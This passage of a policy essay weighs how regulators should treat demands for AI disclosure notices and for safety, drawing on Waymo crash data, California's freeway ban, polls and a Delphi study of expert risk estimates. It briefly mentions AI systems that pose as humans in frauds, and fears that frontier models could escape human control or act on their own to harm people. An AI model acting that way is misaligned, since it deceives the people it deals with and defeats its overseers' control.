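A rule based on thin evidence should include a review date. The Commission promises to review its guidelines "as soon as necessary" but gives no date, and New York's second law doesn't include one either. It would be better to set different terms for opening notices and compulsory reminders. The case for an opening notice rests partly on people's claim not to be deceived, so that duty can stay in force while a regulator reviews its details about every two years. The case for compulsory reminders depends almost entirely on their effects, so they should expire after a few years unless evidence supports renewing them. The wording and the intervals belong in regulations or guidelines, which officials can change faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

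The data that states now plan to collect won't be enough to show whether notices work. California will require annual reports to its suicide-prevention office from July 2027 (Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*). The House text of Washington's law makes companies publish how many users they referred to crisis services in the previous year (Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225*, 2026). A rise in referrals could mean that more people were in distress, that the software got better at spotting them, or that the product had more users.

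A useful review would collect:

- what people believe they were talking to, with separate figures for children, older people and people with disabilities
- how many people hang up, leave or ask for a human after the notice
- how many systems give the notice and answer truthfully in test calls
- how lonely and dependent companion users are, with and without reminders
- how often frauds involve a machine that posed as a person

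Asking whether people remember a notice is a bad substitute for the first item, because many people remember notices they never saw.

A regulator needs a comparison group to learn what the notice itself does. A law that imposes the same reminder on everyone leaves no such group, so it should let the regulator approve trials in which some consenting adults get a different notice or none. A trial would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a notice cuts the share of mistaken users from 5% to 2.5%. To detect a cut from 0.5% to 0.25%, it would need about 9,400 in each group.

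The regulator should also announce in advance which results would change the rule, so that neither companies nor campaigners can reinterpret them later:

| Result | Change to the rule |
| --- | --- |
| Many people are still mistaken after the notice | Rewrite or move it before adding reminders |
| Almost nobody is mistaken without it, including vulnerable users | Widen the exception for obvious cases |
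| Reminders leave companion users lonelier or more dependent | Stop requiring them, or pause them during emotional exchanges |
| Reminders make no measurable difference | Let the requirement expire |
| Honest companies comply and fraudsters don't | Spend more on tracing calls and less on notices |

Lost sales alone shouldn't prompt a change to the disclosure rule, because they may only show that customers didn't want to deal with software. The rule should change if people who hang up are worse off as a result, for example because patients miss appointment reminders. A regulator could then test a shorter notice, or one that names the clinic first.

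## When the demand is for safety

A disclosure notice tells people what a system is and leaves them free to use it, but a rule that requires testing, limits or delay also binds people who would gladly take the risk. If a regulator holds back an AI tool for reading medical scans, patients who would have accepted the untested tool have to wait too. Refusing a safety demand can also do harm, including to people who never used the system, such as a cyclist hit by a driverless car. If the cyclist dies, the mistake can't be reversed, whereas a company that wrongly left out a notice can soon add one.

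Demands for safety also depend more on facts than demands for disclosure do. A receptionist may want to know whether a caller is software even if not knowing does no harm, but few people would want a safety test that made nobody safer. Specialists should therefore have more influence over safety demands than over disclosure, as long as they have evidence. They have plenty of evidence about driverless cars on city streets but very little about the most powerful AI models.

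### Driverless cars on city streets

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, whoever was at fault, which is 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected at the average human rate. They were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with an expected 58.

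This is the company's own analysis. It raises the figure for human drivers to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The adjustment is reasonable, and without it the reduction would still be about 74%.

In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, reached a similar result with earlier data. They found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles. For all crashes serious enough that people would normally report them, the reduction was 68%. It was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. The researchers sorted the crash reports themselves but relied on Waymo for the mileage. No rule requires companies to report their driverless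 miles, and only Waymo volunteers them, so outsiders don't know how often other companies' driverless cars crash per mile.

*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, in which 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable. Among people who had ridden in one, 40% were extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Riding may reassure people, but those who were never nervous are also the most likely to try it, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. Pew also didn't tell respondents the crash figures, so the survey doesn't show how many would change their minds if they knew them.

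### What the crash figures answer

The figures contradict the claim that driverless cars injure more people than human drivers do, at least for Waymo's cars on these cities' surface streets. They also cover people who never chose to take part. By Waymo's count, its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

Waymo's figures don't yet show whether its cars reduce deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so 271 million miles of ordinary driving would involve about three deaths, too few to tell a real improvement from luck. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to judge. Its cities also get little snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts complain the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped.

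Other objections don't depend on the crash rate. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala report an early 2026 survey of 8,567 US adults. Three in four wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and the same share wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. People who had ridden in a driverless car were about three times as likely to trust the technology but just as likely to make these demands, which suggests that the demands don't come simply from fear.

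The demand for manual control still depends partly on facts. IIHS warns that people who supervise a partly automated car grow inattentive, so a passenger who looks up from a phone and grabs the wheel might cause a crash the software would have avoided. A button that makes the car pull over would give passengers some control with less of that danger. The community's demand for a say is harder to meet with engineering, because residents can accept that the cars are safe and still want to influence where the cars stop and which streets they fill.

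People also want someone to be accountable. New California rules let police cite driverless cars for traffic violations and let local officials keep them out of an area during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). The state can also withdraw a company's permission to operate. In 2023, a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise has since lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. These powers would still be needed if crashes were rare, because the victims would still need someone to be held accountable.

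The Cruise accident also shows why unfamiliar failures worry people. A human driver would probably have noticed a person under the car. A single fault can also affect thousands of driverless cars, unlike one human driver's mistake. The average crash rate over past miles can't rule out a bad software update, but it helps put the danger in proportion. By Waymo's figures, an update would have to cause about 840 injury crashes to cancel out the benefit so far.

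Finally, some opposition to self-driving vehicles is about jobs rather than crashes. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). If they did, a perfect safety record would make his job less secure.

### California's freeway ban

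On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. On 5 November three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV called the cars' operation an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the incident at the closure had involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

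Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company hasn't driven enough freeway miles for a separate one. The 82% figure therefore barely applies to the roads in dispute, and officials who gave weight to two alarming incidents weren't necessarily disregarding 271 million miles of relevant evidence.

The DMV also had earlier incidents to consider. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had paused freeway rides in May over the same problem. In June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times, and it resumed service later in the year. The November incidents showed that the fix hadn't fully worked. The lack of injuries is weak reassurance, since a car moving at freeway speed among road workers could easily kill someone.

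Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The ban is narrow enough for Waymo to collect that evidence, because its taxis still run on city streets and it can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

The DMV has apparently not said how reliable the system must be. It could use a standard statistical rule: if a system passes *n* tests in a row, one can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 closures without a mistake, Waymo could claim a failure rate below 1%. But at a rate just under 1%, a fleet that passed 100 closures a day might still enter about one a day. To show a rate below one in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, most of which would have to be staged or simulated.

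### Where nobody can count the outcomes

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, present a harder problem. People fear that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control. No one can measure the rate of these events as they would measure a crash rate, because waiting for enough of them to happen would defeat the purpose of preventing them. The good record of existing models is also limited evidence about a much stronger one, just as a good record on city streets is limited evidence about safety on freeways.

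The public mostly wants more caution. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 US adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly. About eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a poll the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that a majority worried that models would act on their own to harm people.

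People who want AI to be developed more slowly don't necessarily support a particular rule, such as requiring a licence to train large models. But they may still want a slower pace even when a survey question mentions the drawbacks. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

Public demand for AI safety partly reflects distrust of AI companies. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 US survey in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* and found that people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI, while people who trusted the government were more likely to support these measures.

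Some of the officials who may have to respond feel unprepared. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that support for regulating AI among local elected officials rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and that 72% favoured rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. But 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so they need help from specialists, who are themselves divided.

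### What 272 risk experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to pool specialists' judgments about AI risks. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. For each risk in their own field, they estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030, first if governments and companies carried on as usual and then if they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions.

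| Average estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 | As usual | With precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new precautions, and five did with them. Even with precautions, every risk had at least a 5% chance.

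These numbers are less alarming than they look, because the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people *or* cost more than $100 billion, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. US agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by their standards a million deaths would be about 100 times as bad as a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their two thresholds may not match. They also warn that the percentages summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

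The value of precautions depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose a regulator trusts the panel so little that it divides the estimates by ten. It would then expect precautions to cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about one percentage point. That cut would be worth about $1 billion if the catastrophe cost $100 billion, and about $100 billion if it killed a million people. The study can't show which of these the experts had in mind, and they may also have imagined different precautions, because the description was deliberately brief. The study supports taking some precaution, but it doesn't establish whether that should be a test, a licence or a pause.

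The panel wasn't a cross-section of AI specialists either. People who study AI risk and agree to spend three rounds rating it are probably more worried than the average researcher. Most of the AI researchers in University College London's survey thought the benefits at least balanced the risks. Both findings can be true, because a technology can be good on balance and still carry a one-in-ten chance of a $100 billion accident.

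### Calls from inside the industry to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

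In November, Amodei gave details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. David Sacks, one of his advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

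The charge is plausible, because a company with thousands of staff can afford risk assessments that would bankrupt a start-up. It is also a reason to give the chief executives' support less weight than we would normally give a statement against the speaker's interests. They lose nothing by asking for a slowdown until a law binds them, and they kept building in the meantime. The employees' letter is somewhat better evidence, since many signatories probably own shares that would lose value if progress slowed. But we can't tell from either group's motives whether the plan would work. A legislature could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by applying the most expensive duties only to the few companies that train the largest models.

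Experts are on both sides of this dispute, so describing it as experts against the public is misleading. A majority of the public, hundreds of people who build the systems and the heads of several leading companies all want a slower pace. Their opponents include both elected politicians and specialists. Even in 2024, most of the AI experts Pew surveyed were more worried about too little regulation than too much.

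Now that experts have come to agree with the public, officials can't dismiss the demand for safety as ignorance. But the experts' shift doesn't prove that the public understood the danger first. People may want a slowdown because they fear for their jobs, while an engineer may want one because of what a new model did in a test. The public also underestimated how fast AI would improve, so many people were calling for caution about a weaker technology than the one that arrived.

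The remaining dispute is partly about facts, such as whether China would also slow down or would overtake the US, and partly about priorities. Slightly fewer than half of the adults in AP-NORC's poll thought it highly important for the government to focus on competing with China.

### Precaution can be dangerous too

People who want a slowdown often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a mild and a strong form. The mild form, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is hard to object to. Under it, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The strong form, in the 1998 Wingspread Statement by a group of scientists and campaigners, also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

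Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precautions create risks of their own. If the principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, it forbids both allowing a technology and banning it. He thinks people miss this because they notice only the more vivid of the two dangers.

Driverless cars illustrate the objection. If cities had kept them out until they were perfect, people would have done the driving, and by Waymo's figures there would have been about 840 more injury crashes across the company's five areas. Waymo also cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

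One reply is to limit the principle to cases where it makes sense. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues for avoiding the worst possible outcome only when nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, that outcome is unacceptable, and people care relatively little about what they give up by playing safe. Driverless cars fail the first condition because the probabilities are now fairly well known. Frontier AI seems to meet the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful, since someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about the research that a long pause would delay.

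Another reply appeals to irreversibility. A government can lift a delay, but it can't reverse a catastrophe, so waiting keeps more options open. Sunstein accepts a version of this for catastrophic risks. But waiting has value only if someone learns something in the meantime. Let *p* be the chance that a new model would cause a disaster, *q* the chance that testing during the delay would reveal the danger in time, *L* the loss from the disaster and *B* the benefit lost by waiting. The delay is worthwhile if

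*p* × *q* × *L* > *B*.

Suppose *p* is 1% and the disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay. If testing has a 30% chance of revealing the danger, the delay prevents three times as much expected harm as it causes. If the chance is only 5%, it prevents half as much as it causes. So a 90-day wait could be justified if evaluators have full access to the model, even when a year's wait without any testing is not.

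If the loss is human extinction, *L* is so large that almost any delay seems justified. Sunstein's objection still applies in a different form, because the delay might itself make extinction more likely, for instance by letting a less careful developer build the system first. With the numbers above, testing removes 0.3 percentage points of risk, so a delay that added more than that would do more harm than good. Nobody can measure either figure well. This uncertainty is the best argument for the international effort the employees asked for, since a delay that every leading developer observes doesn't put any of them ahead.

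### Who has to prove what

Expert evidence should override a safety demand when:

- the people making the demand want it because they expect harm, and would drop it if the harm didn't occur
- the harm happens often enough to count, and the counts cover the setting in dispute
- someone without a stake in the result has checked the counts
- the rule would withhold a real benefit

If people demand a ban on Waymo's cars in Phoenix because they believe the cars injure more people than human drivers do, the demand meets all four conditions and officials should refuse it. Officials can still give residents a say in where the cars go.

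When the evidence doesn't cover the setting, a safety demand should stand temporarily if the possible harm is grave, it falls on people who didn't choose the risk, and testing could clarify it. The freeway ban meets these conditions, and so does a short wait for outside tests before a company releases a much stronger AI model or uses it to build the next one. The restriction should allow the tests and specify what result would end it. An indefinite pause without such an end condition is much harder to justify, because its supporters could reject any evidence as insufficient.

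The burden of proof should normally fall on the developer, who creates the risk and holds most of the evidence. Experts in the Delphi study rated developers of general-purpose AI and governments as the most responsible for dealing with AI's risks, and users and the wider public as the most exposed to them. If a company keeps its evidence secret and no independent evaluator has seen it, a regulator should treat the burden as unmet.

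But no developer can prove that a system will never do harm, so the standard has to require a finite amount of evidence. California requires makers of ordinary driverless cars to test them for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to offer rides to the public (Fredly 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). This testing may catch gross faults, but it can't show that a car is safe. At the human crash rate Waymo uses, even a car five times as dangerous as an average driver would have about a 39% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Most of the evidence has to come after release. That is acceptable for a few hundred taxis that the state can take off the road, but much less so for an AI model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

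Once a system has a long record of safe use in one setting, the burden of proof should move to those who still want to restrict it there. Most of that record still applies after a minor update, but the developer of a much more capable AI model has to produce new evidence, even if its predecessors caused no trouble.
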